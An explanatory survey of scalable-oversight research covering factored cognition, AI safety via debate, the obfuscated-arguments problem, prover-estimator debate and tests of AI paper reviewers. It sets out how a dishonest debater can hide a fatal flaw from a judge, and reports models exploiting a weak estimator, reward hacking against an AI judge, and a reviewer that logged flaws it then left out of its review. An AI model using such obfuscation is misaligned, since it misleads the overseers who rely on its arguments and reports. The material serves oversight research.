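The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that some problems can't be split without losing a crucial consideration. Many tasks can be split, as production lines show, but an oversight method built on factored cognition has to split every subproblem it meets, and Wentworth argues that one failure could defeat it. An engineer sympathetic to this view gives the example of a laser fault that is best fixed by changing an algorithm, which someone who worked only on the laser would be unlikely to think of.

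Wentworth offers this as a deliberately one-sided intuition, based mainly on experience of companies, where coordination is difficult even among people who want to help. Wentworth also cites another Ought experiment, in which people took turns working on a programming puzzle for a few minutes each and passed on their notes. According to a participant, the notes were mostly useless, and eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle alone. This account is second-hand. One reply is that Ought deliberately chose very hard tasks, so a failure is weak evidence about easier ones.

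Critics of the objection also point out that companies accomplish things no individual could, largely by dividing the work. Wentworth answers that a large group may succeed because some members understand a large part of the problem, whereas factored cognition requires everyone's part to be small. Another reply is that copies of one AI model, unlike employees, would have no rival careers to protect, and that developers could train a single model in an elaborate system of cooperation and then copy it at little cost. Wentworth doubts that this removes the main difficulty, because people with the same goal still struggle to convey what they know.

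Mathematics and markets are the best examples of problems that can be handled one step at a time. A mathematician can use a lemma without rereading its proof, and a manufacturer can buy a standard part knowing little beyond its price and specifications. Wentworth accepts that competitive markets split production problems well, and is much more optimistic about mathematics than about questions that involve the real world. But in both cases, people have already found a short description that tells the next person everything they need. Ought's judges had no such description of the high-school activists, because the relevant facts were spread across the review. Even in mathematics, a long argument may contain a flaw that neither side of a debate can locate.

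Checking an argument should be easier to divide into parts than solving a problem, because the author has already set out the steps. But Wentworth's objection applies to the context that each step leaves out.

### Who checks that the parts add up?

Someone must still judge whether the subclaims jointly imply the claim, however finely an argument is split. Rafael Harth, who has written on the theory of factored cognition, points out that this judgment happens in one person's head and can't be delegated. Harth suggests asking how quickly the judgment gets harder as the original question gets harder. If it becomes too hard for the judge, making the other pieces smaller won't help.

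Ought gave this task to the judges who assumed the subclaims were true, and those judges should have rejected the argument about the film banned in China. Factored evaluation can therefore test for structural flaws if someone first builds a suitable tree. Building the tree is reconstruction, and in Ought's experiment an expert who had read the whole review did it. For the faulty proof that n² ≥ 2n, a tree would place the cases n ≥ 2 and n ≤ 0 directly below the claim, and one judge would have to decide whether they cover every integer. If the judges instead received a plain list of statements, none of them would be assigned to check this.

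Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, show how even a plain list of true events can mislead. They used a language model to rewrite summaries of books and television episodes with the events in a different order. Every event still happens in the story, but the new order suggests false causes. For example, if a man's violence led to a breakup and his former partner later went out with someone else, placing the violence after the outing makes it seem that she provoked it.

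Zheng and colleagues scored each checker by how often it rated a true summary above an altered one, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.5% when it checked the facts one at a time and 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the source. The model and the texts were the same, so this is a clear case of local checks missing a structural flaw. Reading the whole text was still a weak remedy, and its score fell to 58.6% on the most subtle changes. They also built a checker that tests the order of events as well as individual facts, and it outperformed the earlier fact-by-fact methods by more than 8%.

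Splitting a claim into parts can work better when each part comes with the right evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) divided 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 subclaims, and people marked the passages in news articles that bore on each one. A language model then judged the original rumours. The subclaims helped when each came with its own passages and a reliable verdict, but they often made the results worse when the model received the same full set of articles after every subclaim. Wrong verdicts on subclaims also harmed the results more than saying the evidence was insufficient, which suggests that judges of single steps should be free to abstain.

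Splitting an argument into pieces is not guaranteed to preserve its meaning. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the research it covers for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. It also notes that a logically sound claim can mislead if readers infer more than the premises support. Checking arithmetic claims looks more promising. One system in the survey uses a logic solver to check financial claims against company filings. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

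*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of dividing up the work of checking proofs, using 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems. Its full method first rewrites the proof into modules with stated premises. Grading each original step in isolation gave a worse balance of errors found and false positives than this method, and so did grading each step with the whole solution in view.

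## Can debate expose a flaw that neither side can locate?

Debate requires a judge to assess only one step of an argument, chosen by an opponent, whereas factored evaluation requires someone to judge every step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI models to compete in a game. Both models see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model provided the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

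The judge of a debate doesn't have to weigh every consideration. In an example from "AI safety via debate", one model recommends a holiday in Alaska and another recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind.

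Irving and colleagues also show how debate could settle a dispute about the number of primes in a range. Suppose a debater claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. In each round, the debater must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and the challenger picks a half with a wrong count.

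| Range in dispute | Claimed number of primes in each half | Challenger picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to add up the counts and notice that 15 = 3 × 5. A dispute about the first million numbers would take about 20 rounds.

Debate can also let a judge confirm a structural flaw with a local check. For example, the faulty proof that n² ≥ 2n for every integer n omits the case n = 1. A challenger who has noticed the gap can say "try n = 1", and the judge only has to compare 1 with 2. The judge doesn't need to reconstruct the argument because the challenger has already done so. But this works only if the honest side can locate the flaw.

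Irving and colleagues prove a theorem about debaters who play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. They replace the human judge with an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Debate before such a judge can settle any question that an algorithm could answer with a similarly limited amount of memory, even if the calculation would take exponentially long. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy, and say it is an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in practice.

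### An argument with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false claim in which neither side can tell which step is wrong.

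Their simplest illustration uses prime factors. A computer can often show that a number is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers) without finding those smaller numbers. For example, if 91 were prime, a theorem of Fermat's implies that 2⁹⁰ would leave remainder 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 must be composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 = 7 × 13. Factoring 91 is easy, but no known method can factor RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number also known to be composite, in a practical amount of time.

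Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any smaller prime factors. The honest debater reports the result of a test like Fermat's and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. A debater who could always tell would be able to find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range.

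Suppose the dishonest debater splits the search into 100 ranges, and exactly one contains a factor. (The real search would need vastly more ranges before a person could check one.) To the honest debater, each range is 99% likely to be free of factors, so a challenge to any one of them looks weak. A debater who knew which range contained the factor could lead the judge to it by halving the set of ranges seven times, but one who had to guess would have a 1% chance of picking it.

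The judge learns almost nothing from checking a few steps of a 100-step argument. If the judge starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the argument is flawed, finding that one randomly chosen step is correct lowers that probability to 49.7%. After 50 correct steps, it is still 33%. The judge would have to check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe from formal logic for hiding a flaw. To support a claim P, the dishonest debater chooses a statement B that both sides think is about 50% likely, and offers two subclaims:

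1. If B, then P.
2. If subclaim 1 is true, then P.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If P is true, both subclaims are therefore true. If P is false, exactly one subclaim is false, and which one depends on B. The debater can then support each subclaim in the same way, using new statements in place of B. After seven rounds there are 128 subclaims. Only one of them is false if P is false, so each looks more than 99% likely to be true.

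The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It must also be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, the dishonest debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false ones to defend almost anything.

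### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they studied, which included problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In one of their argument trees, the dishonest answer is "It speeds up". Two subclaims are meant to support it, and each has further subclaims beneath it. At the early branches, it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by going through every node. One reader pointed out that in the ball debate, the honest debater's probabilities matched those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

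Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. An honest argument about the iceberg problem had more than 20 nodes with only one branch complete. The debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of those nodes, and would have had to rebuild that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg. In two other honest arguments, both less than half complete, the largest disagreement about a final subclaim was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable.

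They don't report how often dishonest debaters won this way. They show that people can construct obfuscated arguments in a real subject, but don't measure how common or successful those arguments would be in debates between AI models.

### "One of these steps must be wrong"

In the factoring debate, the honest debater can truthfully say, "One of your steps must be wrong, because I can prove the opposite." But the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's proof. Either way, the judge sees a long argument, with one side saying that every step is sound and the other saying that each has a small chance of being wrong.

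Obfuscated arguments will win if the judge requires the critic to find the bad step, but a dishonest critic can defeat any long, sound argument if the judge accepts an objection that doesn't identify the step.

The honest debater could escape this problem by showing that a competent critic would have found any mistake. That may work for factoring. Checking a proof that a primality test works is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that it is sound. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring argument itself to defeat debate. This case is harder to make in physics, where an expert may distrust an approach after working on many similar problems. The expert may be right but unable to explain that intuition to the judge.

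An obfuscated argument can have a valid structure. In the factoring example, the ranges cover every possible factor, and the conclusion would follow if each claim about a range were true. The only flaw is one false claim, which an ordinary local check would expose if anyone knew which claim to check.

Barnes and Christiano encountered structural flaws as a separate problem. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression, leaving the honest debater no false claim to challenge. To fix this, they added a question to each round about which answer that round's claims best supported, and the honest debater could dispute the answer to that question instead of a claim. The question serves the same purpose as the judgment in Ought's experiment about whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the main claim.

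### Doubly-efficient debate

One response is to require the whole argument in writing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains doubly-efficient debate, a method that Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2023. The first model carries out a procedure and writes down every step, including its predictions of how a person would answer any questions of judgment. The second model flags one step as wrong, and a person checks that step.

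For example, a researcher might want to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The procedure would be to find studies, reject those with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgment, and there may be hundreds of such questions. With doubly-efficient debate, the number of questions a person must answer stays constant however long the procedure is. The honest model needs only slightly more computation than carrying out the procedure once, even if its opponent uses far more.

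This avoids obfuscation because the second model can check every step of the written argument. A dishonest model that claimed RSA-2048 was prime would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which is impossible in practice. But the method assumes that the first model can write out a complete argument in steps that people can judge. A model might solve a problem quickly using patterns it learned from enormous amounts of data, even though an explanation that people could check would be too long to produce.

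Letting the first model state some answers without justification and expand only the one its opponent challenges shortens the argument but brings back the original problem. The model can rely on questions that neither side can answer and get exactly one wrong.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a possible test for this. The second model could multiply two primes it chose and ask a fresh copy of the first model which ranges contain factors of the result. Since the second model knows the factors, it can show when the first model falsely claims it can answer such questions. For some problems, however, nobody knows how to create realistic test questions with known answers. A reader also pointed out that the fresh copy could reply "I don't know". That reply would count against it only if the test question were as hard as the original, which the researchers could not guarantee.

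### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take a different approach. The second model no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to give reasonable probabilities, so they call it the estimator. The first model, the prover, has to show that a particular probability is too high or too low. A debate proceeds as follows:

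1. The prover says whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. A random draw with that probability produces a verdict of true or false, and the prover receives a small reward if it matches the prover's answer.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims and predicts whether the estimator's probability for the claim was too low, too high or about right.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
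4. A random draw from these probabilities labels each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule determines whether the original claim would then be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the predicted direction, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim to divide further, and the process repeats with the estimator's probability for that subclaim.
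6. When the remaining claim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true, and the prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator was.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. Rewards grow in later rounds, so a prover who has answered honestly can recover earlier losses once the estimator's mistake is revealed.

Suppose again that an argument has one flaw among 100 steps, and that the prover divides it into those steps in a single round. The estimator correctly gives the conclusion a probability of 0. It also assumes that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one, so it gives each step a 99% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in that round.

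Next, the prover picks a step and predicts that 99% is too low. The prover gains 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 if the step is sound and loses 0.99 if it is the flawed one. For a random step, the average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so a prover who can't locate the flaw gains nothing by hiding it.

### Which arguments are stable enough?

A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities when all 100 steps are sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest prover's success only if its argument is ρ-stable, meaning that small chances of error in the individual subclaims add up to only a small chance that the conclusion is wrong.

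To state this in symbols, let z be the correct answers to the subclaims and M(z) the resulting verdict on the main claim. Let z′ be a randomly chosen set of answers in which each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The division into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every such way of choosing z′,

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε.

A few errors matter less when ρ is smaller. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of judging a drug by whether most studies support it. The table shows the definition applied to 99 studies and to the 100-step argument.

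| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies support the drug, and 66 of 99 do | 17 | About 4 |
| Most studies support the drug, and 50 of 99 do | 1 | 50 |
| All 100 steps of a proof must be correct | 1 | 100 |

For the proof, suppose exactly one step is wrong and each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. Then ε is 1%, but the conclusion fails every time, so ρ must be at least 100. To overturn the majority of 66 studies, at least 17 must be wrong. If each study is equally likely to be among the 17, each has a 26% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1/0.26, or about 4.

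This affects whether the estimator gains by lying. With ρ set to 4 and a single round of subclaims, an honest prover earns 1/16, or about 0.06, against an honest estimator. If the estimator falsely says that the sound 100-step proof contains one hidden flaw, the prover earns only 0.01 when the judge confirms a step, so the estimator gains. To make a similar claim about the 66 studies, the estimator has to give each about a 26% chance of being wrong. The prover then earns about 0.26 when the judge confirms a study, and the estimator does worse than if it had been honest.

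Setting ρ to 100 would remove the estimator's advantage for the proof, but the honest prover's reward would fall to 1/10,000. Training could then need a very large number of debates to detect the difference. Repeatedly splitting the proof in half does not help either. Each split has ρ = 2 because both halves must be right, and after seven rounds the combined factor is 2⁷ = 128, about the same as the number of steps.

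An unstable argument therefore fails even if it is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as the safe choice because people's judgments are imprecise, so an argument that depends on every one of them deserves suspicion. This policy is reasonable for evidence from many studies, but it excludes most long proofs. The researchers suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for the rest.

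The guarantee also applies only on average over many questions, not to each one. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but constructing it requires the correct answers, so the proof doesn't provide a way to train one. The bound on the estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so a practical debate would have to use only a few at a time. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

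*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method with a stronger guarantee. The first debater says which subclaims are true. The second can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that subclaim. The second debater therefore doesn't need to know where the flaw is. If a debater claims that 66 of 99 studies support a drug, but fewer than half do, a random choice from the 66 has at least a 26% chance of exposing a false claim. Eleven random choices have more than a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

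Li and colleagues' method works for each individual question. In each d-round debate, it catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so the debaters may have to repeat the debate many times. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if human judgment is the only way to learn whether a step is true. For a proof in which every step matters, the number of steps that must be checked grows in proportion to the proof's length. Debate can therefore expose a flaw that neither side can locate if the argument could fail only through many errors. If a single error is enough, someone has to know something about where it is, or the judge has to check a large share of the steps.

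These theorems don't solve the problem of structural flaws, because Li and colleagues assume that people can easily check whether the answers to the subclaims would settle the main question. Someone would still have to notice an omitted case.

### When is obfuscation possible?

Barnes praised the theory of prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of the original problem, which was to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A method that rejects both avoids accepting obfuscated arguments but doesn't solve that problem.

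Barnes sees two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, because the recipe for constructing them might fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together. Second, debaters may usually be able to find a short, stable argument for anything they know. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But there are exceptions. For example, a model might learn to translate a language from a large body of untranslated text, yet have no short argument that a particular translation is right.

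The other possibility is a method for testing whether the debaters would recognize a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians checking a primality test can use concepts they understand to judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, but nobody has a comparable shortcut for finding the factors of RSA-2048. If debaters could show that they have such a shortcut for recognizing flaws, a judge could trust a long argument even though a single error would invalidate it.

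A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* offered a related reason for optimism. To hide a flaw, a debater has to spread the chance of error over many steps, which is easy when searching for a number's factors but may be difficult in other subjects. A debater who invents many false claims might also soon contradict one of them. Both are conjectures, and experiments would need to show how often they hold.

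### What experiments have tested

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in 2018 on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs chose the few pixels that the judge, a classifier, could see. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Researchers then turned to reading comprehension, mostly using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. In the first experiments, short debates didn't make judges more accurate. Later, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models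 helped weaker AI judges.

In these later experiments, the debaters could read the passage but the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate could help simply because the debaters showed the judge relevant evidence. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

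In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 factual claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. In each session, a participant judged a claim, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one consultant, and then judged the claim again. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

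| Participants and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| All, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream views, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical views, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate mainly protected people from a misleading adviser. When a consultant argued against an initially correct judgment, about half of the participants abandoned it. People with mainstream views switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of all their consultancy sessions and 8.6% of all their debate sessions. Sceptics' final accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the two methods.

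Carro and colleagues ran a larger human study, with 507 participants and debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about ten scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% to 48.8%). The gain from debate was statistically significant, but its size is hard to interpret because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only slightly above it.

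Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This matters for training, which would usually need AI judges because there would be too many debates for people to judge.

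There is better evidence that debate helps in training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate, after an earlier attempt to train debaters had produced no significant improvement. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with training a single model to score well with an AI judge on mathematics problems. The single model's scores kept rising, but its true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With debate, both rose together.

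Long exchanges may not be necessary. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a model proposed a solution to a problem in code, logic or mathematics, and a critic chose whether to agree with it. The judge did just as well after reading the solution and the critic's opening speech as after reading further rebuttals. The critic's first objection seems to have provided most of the benefit, so the result doesn't support the idea that debate helps the judge by repeatedly narrowing the dispute.

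Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models for prover-estimator debate using QuALITY questions. The prover and the estimator started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and a stronger model gave the final verdicts. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative strategies instead of learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach.

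The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the models may have been too weak for the task. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the stronger model's verdicts on subclaims, whereas in the original method its reward is the opposite of the prover's. The failure shows that the theory doesn't guarantee successful training, but it is weak evidence of how a more capable model would do with the original rules.

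None of these experiments measured how well debate exposes structural flaws in long arguments. Rahman and colleagues used short factual claims, and Carro and colleagues limited debaters to 100 words per turn. The reading-comprehension debates involved long passages, but the judge had to choose the right answer rather than evaluate the passage's argument. The studies of mathematics and code scored whether the final solution was right without separating local errors from structural flaws.

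Barnes and Christiano's physics debates came closest to testing long arguments, but produced no detection rates. Barnes favours future experiments with well-informed, trained judges and a demanding standard, such as whether debate leads to the right answer with very high reliability. Even a real gain of a few percentage points over a baseline could leave an overseer unable to trust a long argument.

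## Do AI reviewers notice when a paper's conclusions do not follow?

A research paper can draw a broader conclusion than its evidence supports even when all its numbers are right. This matters more now that conferences use automatic reviewers, AI systems that write reviews of papers. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *FLAWS* that AAAI, a major AI conference, added such reviews to those of human experts for its 2026 meeting.

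Medical journals have tested human reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts, and researchers now test AI reviewers the same way. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) focused on structural flaws. They damaged the reasoning in good papers and compared the AI reviews of the original and damaged versions. The final version of their paper appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026.

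### A graph of a paper's reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych represent an empirical paper as a dependency graph, a diagram with arrows from each premise to the statements it supports. The graph has four levels. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support findings, which are the paper's claimed contributions to knowledge.

A finding is sound only if all the conclusions beneath it are sound and together support it. The same rule applies to conclusions and the results beneath them. A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it. Dycke and Gurevych also assume that every result and conclusion in the graph is an essential step.

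Suppose a team trains a language model in a new way, and its accuracy rises from 71% to 74% on one test and from 60% to 66% on another. From these results, the team concludes that the new training helped on both tests. Its finding is that the training helps this model on tasks of this kind. If someone changes the finding to "the training helps all language models", the results and the conclusion are still correct, but the finding no longer follows from the conclusion.

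Judging a method takes outside knowledge, such as what counts as good practice in a field. A reviewer can judge the arrows above the results mostly from the paper itself, so Dycke and Gurevych tested only those. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to extract each paper's graph and then break it in one of three places.

| Level changed | How the support breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A correlation becomes a cause, a cause and its effect trade places, or a condition disappears | A system that beat certain earlier systems now beats "all existing models" |
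| Conclusion | The paper claims something extra that no experiment supports | A 5% gain in accuracy is joined by a 7% gain that nobody measured |
| Result | A result becomes weaker or turns negative, while the conclusion stays the same | A score of 0.907 in a table becomes 0.807 |

The model then adjusted related passages so that the paper still read smoothly. Each damaged version contained one kind of flaw, in the finding the model had ranked most important.

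Language models can write quite different reviews after trivial changes to a paper, so a difference between two reviews is weak evidence on its own that the reviewer noticed bad reasoning. Dycke and Gurevych therefore also made harmless versions by switching between active and passive voice or American and British spelling, adding small language mistakes, or rearranging the layout. A reviewer that notices bad reasoning should react more strongly to the damaged versions than to the harmless ones.

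### Reviews that did not change

The experiment used 133 papers accepted at leading AI and language-processing conferences, along with 391 damaged versions and 540 harmless ones. Of the twelve automatic reviewers, some were general language models with a reviewing prompt, two were models trained on past reviews, and one split the work into a tree of questions. For each pair of reviews, Dycke and Gurevych compared the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score.

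No reviewer reacted significantly more to the damaged papers than to the harmless versions on any of the three measures.

To check that the measures could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych simulated an ideal reviewer. They took a review of the original paper, paraphrased it, added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the score. This time all three measures showed a significant difference. On average, the gap between damaged and harmless versions was 1.70 times the ordinary variation between reviews of harmless versions, compared with 0.13 times for the most responsive real reviewer.

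That comparison favors the simulated reviewer, whose reviews were much more consistent than those of the real reviewers. When only the surface of a paper changed, 96% of the distinct points in the simulated reviewer's two reviews appeared in both, compared with 27% to 57% for the real reviewers. A modest reaction to a flaw is much harder to detect when half of the review changes anyway. A real reviewer could also have mentioned the flaw in place of another complaint about soundness without changing the counts.

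The fatal flaws therefore had no detectable effect on the reviews as a whole, though some individual reviews may have mentioned them. Dycke and Gurevych measured the overall effect because a reviewer has many concerns to weigh and can't list them all. The overall effect is also what matters to an editor who relies on a review's tone and score.

The test may have missed small effects. One reviewer, based on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, differed in tone between the two kinds of version (p = 0.011). After correction for the number of reviewers tested, the p-value was 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

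The altered papers were imperfect too. Human annotators found that only 77% of the statements in a sample of the extracted graphs were accurate. They judged that 90% of the damaging edits harmed a paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about this. For example, it isn't obvious that adding "significant" to a claim makes it false. If a tenth of the damaged papers were actually sound, the average reaction would shrink by about a tenth, which is too little to hide a strong reaction.

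A more serious problem is that some reviewers didn't see the whole argument. Dycke and Gurevych removed all appendices and cut off the end of any paper too long for a model to handle well, so a reviewer could be missing the concluding section it needed to compare with the results.

The models are also old. Dycke and Gurevych ran the reviewers between May and July 2025. Several reviewers used a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, and the newest model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025. The experiment tested those systems carefully, but its results are a poor guide to what later models can do.

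### Flaws that stayed in the notes

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) reused the altered papers to test a reviewer that keeps a log while it reads. At each step, ProReviewer receives the passage it has just opened, the table of contents and its log. It records the paper's claims, its questions and other observations, then selects what to read next. A claim starts as "to be verified" and can become supported, weak or invalid. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite log entries.

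In one illustration, a paper's introduction claims that a method is robust across domains. ProReviewer logs the claim, finds that the experiments cover only one domain and records the mismatch. This is partial reconstruction, since the system connects claims with their evidence but never sets out the whole argument.

Fang and colleagues used 115 of the papers, each in three damaged versions. They had another language model decide whether any weakness listed in a review identified the planted flaw. The table gives the percentage of flaws each system reported. The first four systems are 8-billion-parameter models trained to review, and the other three are sets of prompts for a 397-billion-parameter model.

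| System | Altered findings | Altered results | Altered conclusions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| ReviewRL (reimplemented) | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepReview | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| AgentReview | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |

ReviewRL is the most useful comparison because Fang and colleagues gave it the same base model, training stages and rewards as ProReviewer. The difference between 17% and 27% therefore probably comes from how ProReviewer reads a paper and keeps notes.

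The three prompted systems detected altered findings less often than altered results. An altered result usually leaves a number that conflicts with the text, whereas the only sign of an altered finding may be the word "all" or a reversed cause. This difference fits the worry that reviewers catch local errors and miss structural flaws, but the same systems detected altered conclusions, which are also unsupported claims, at least as often as altered results. Nobody matched the three kinds of edit for difficulty, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

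The detection rates are approximate. People checked a sample of the judging model's decisions and found that 88% of the detections it had counted were correct. The incorrect ones included vague requests to discuss how far the results generalize, which resemble the planted flaw without identifying it. The test used only papers with planted flaws, so it doesn't measure how often ProReviewer would make the same objection to a sound paper.

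Fang and colleagues then examined 150 flaws that ProReviewer had failed to report, 50 of each kind:

- Altered results: in about half of the cases, ProReviewer didn't compare the changed value with the relevant table or figure. In one example, the altered table no longer showed the method beating its rival, but ProReviewer accepted the text's claim that it did.
- Altered conclusions: in 44% of the cases, the log recorded the problem but the review left it out. One log marked a claim as weak because it overstated the results, yet the review complained only about missing comparisons and limited experiments.
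- Altered findings: the hardest cases reversed cause and effect. There were 12 of these, and ProReviewer mentioned only three of them, vaguely.

If the sample is typical, ProReviewer noticed about 59% of the altered conclusions but reported only 27%. The estimate adds the 27% it reported to the 32% it noticed but did not report (44% of the remaining 73%). An overseer who read only the reviews would conclude that the system misses most of these flaws, when in many cases it noticed the flaw but failed to include it in the review.

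Reporting everything in the log would mean repeating its errors. In an audit of 172 log entries that reviews had cited, 13% misrepresented the paper. One entry took a value from the wrong row of a table. Another attributed an explanation to the paper that was not in the passage the entry cited.

### Higher detection rates in 2026

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, obtained much better results with newer models. They planted 357 errors of four types, each at three levels of severity, in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning.

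| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A quoted value is slightly off | A condition on the cited result disappears | The cited conclusion is reversed |
| Numbers | The abstract and the text differ in the second decimal place | Two digits trade places | Percentages add up to more than 100 |
| Mathematics | A minor term has the wrong sign | A term is missing | The units make no sense |
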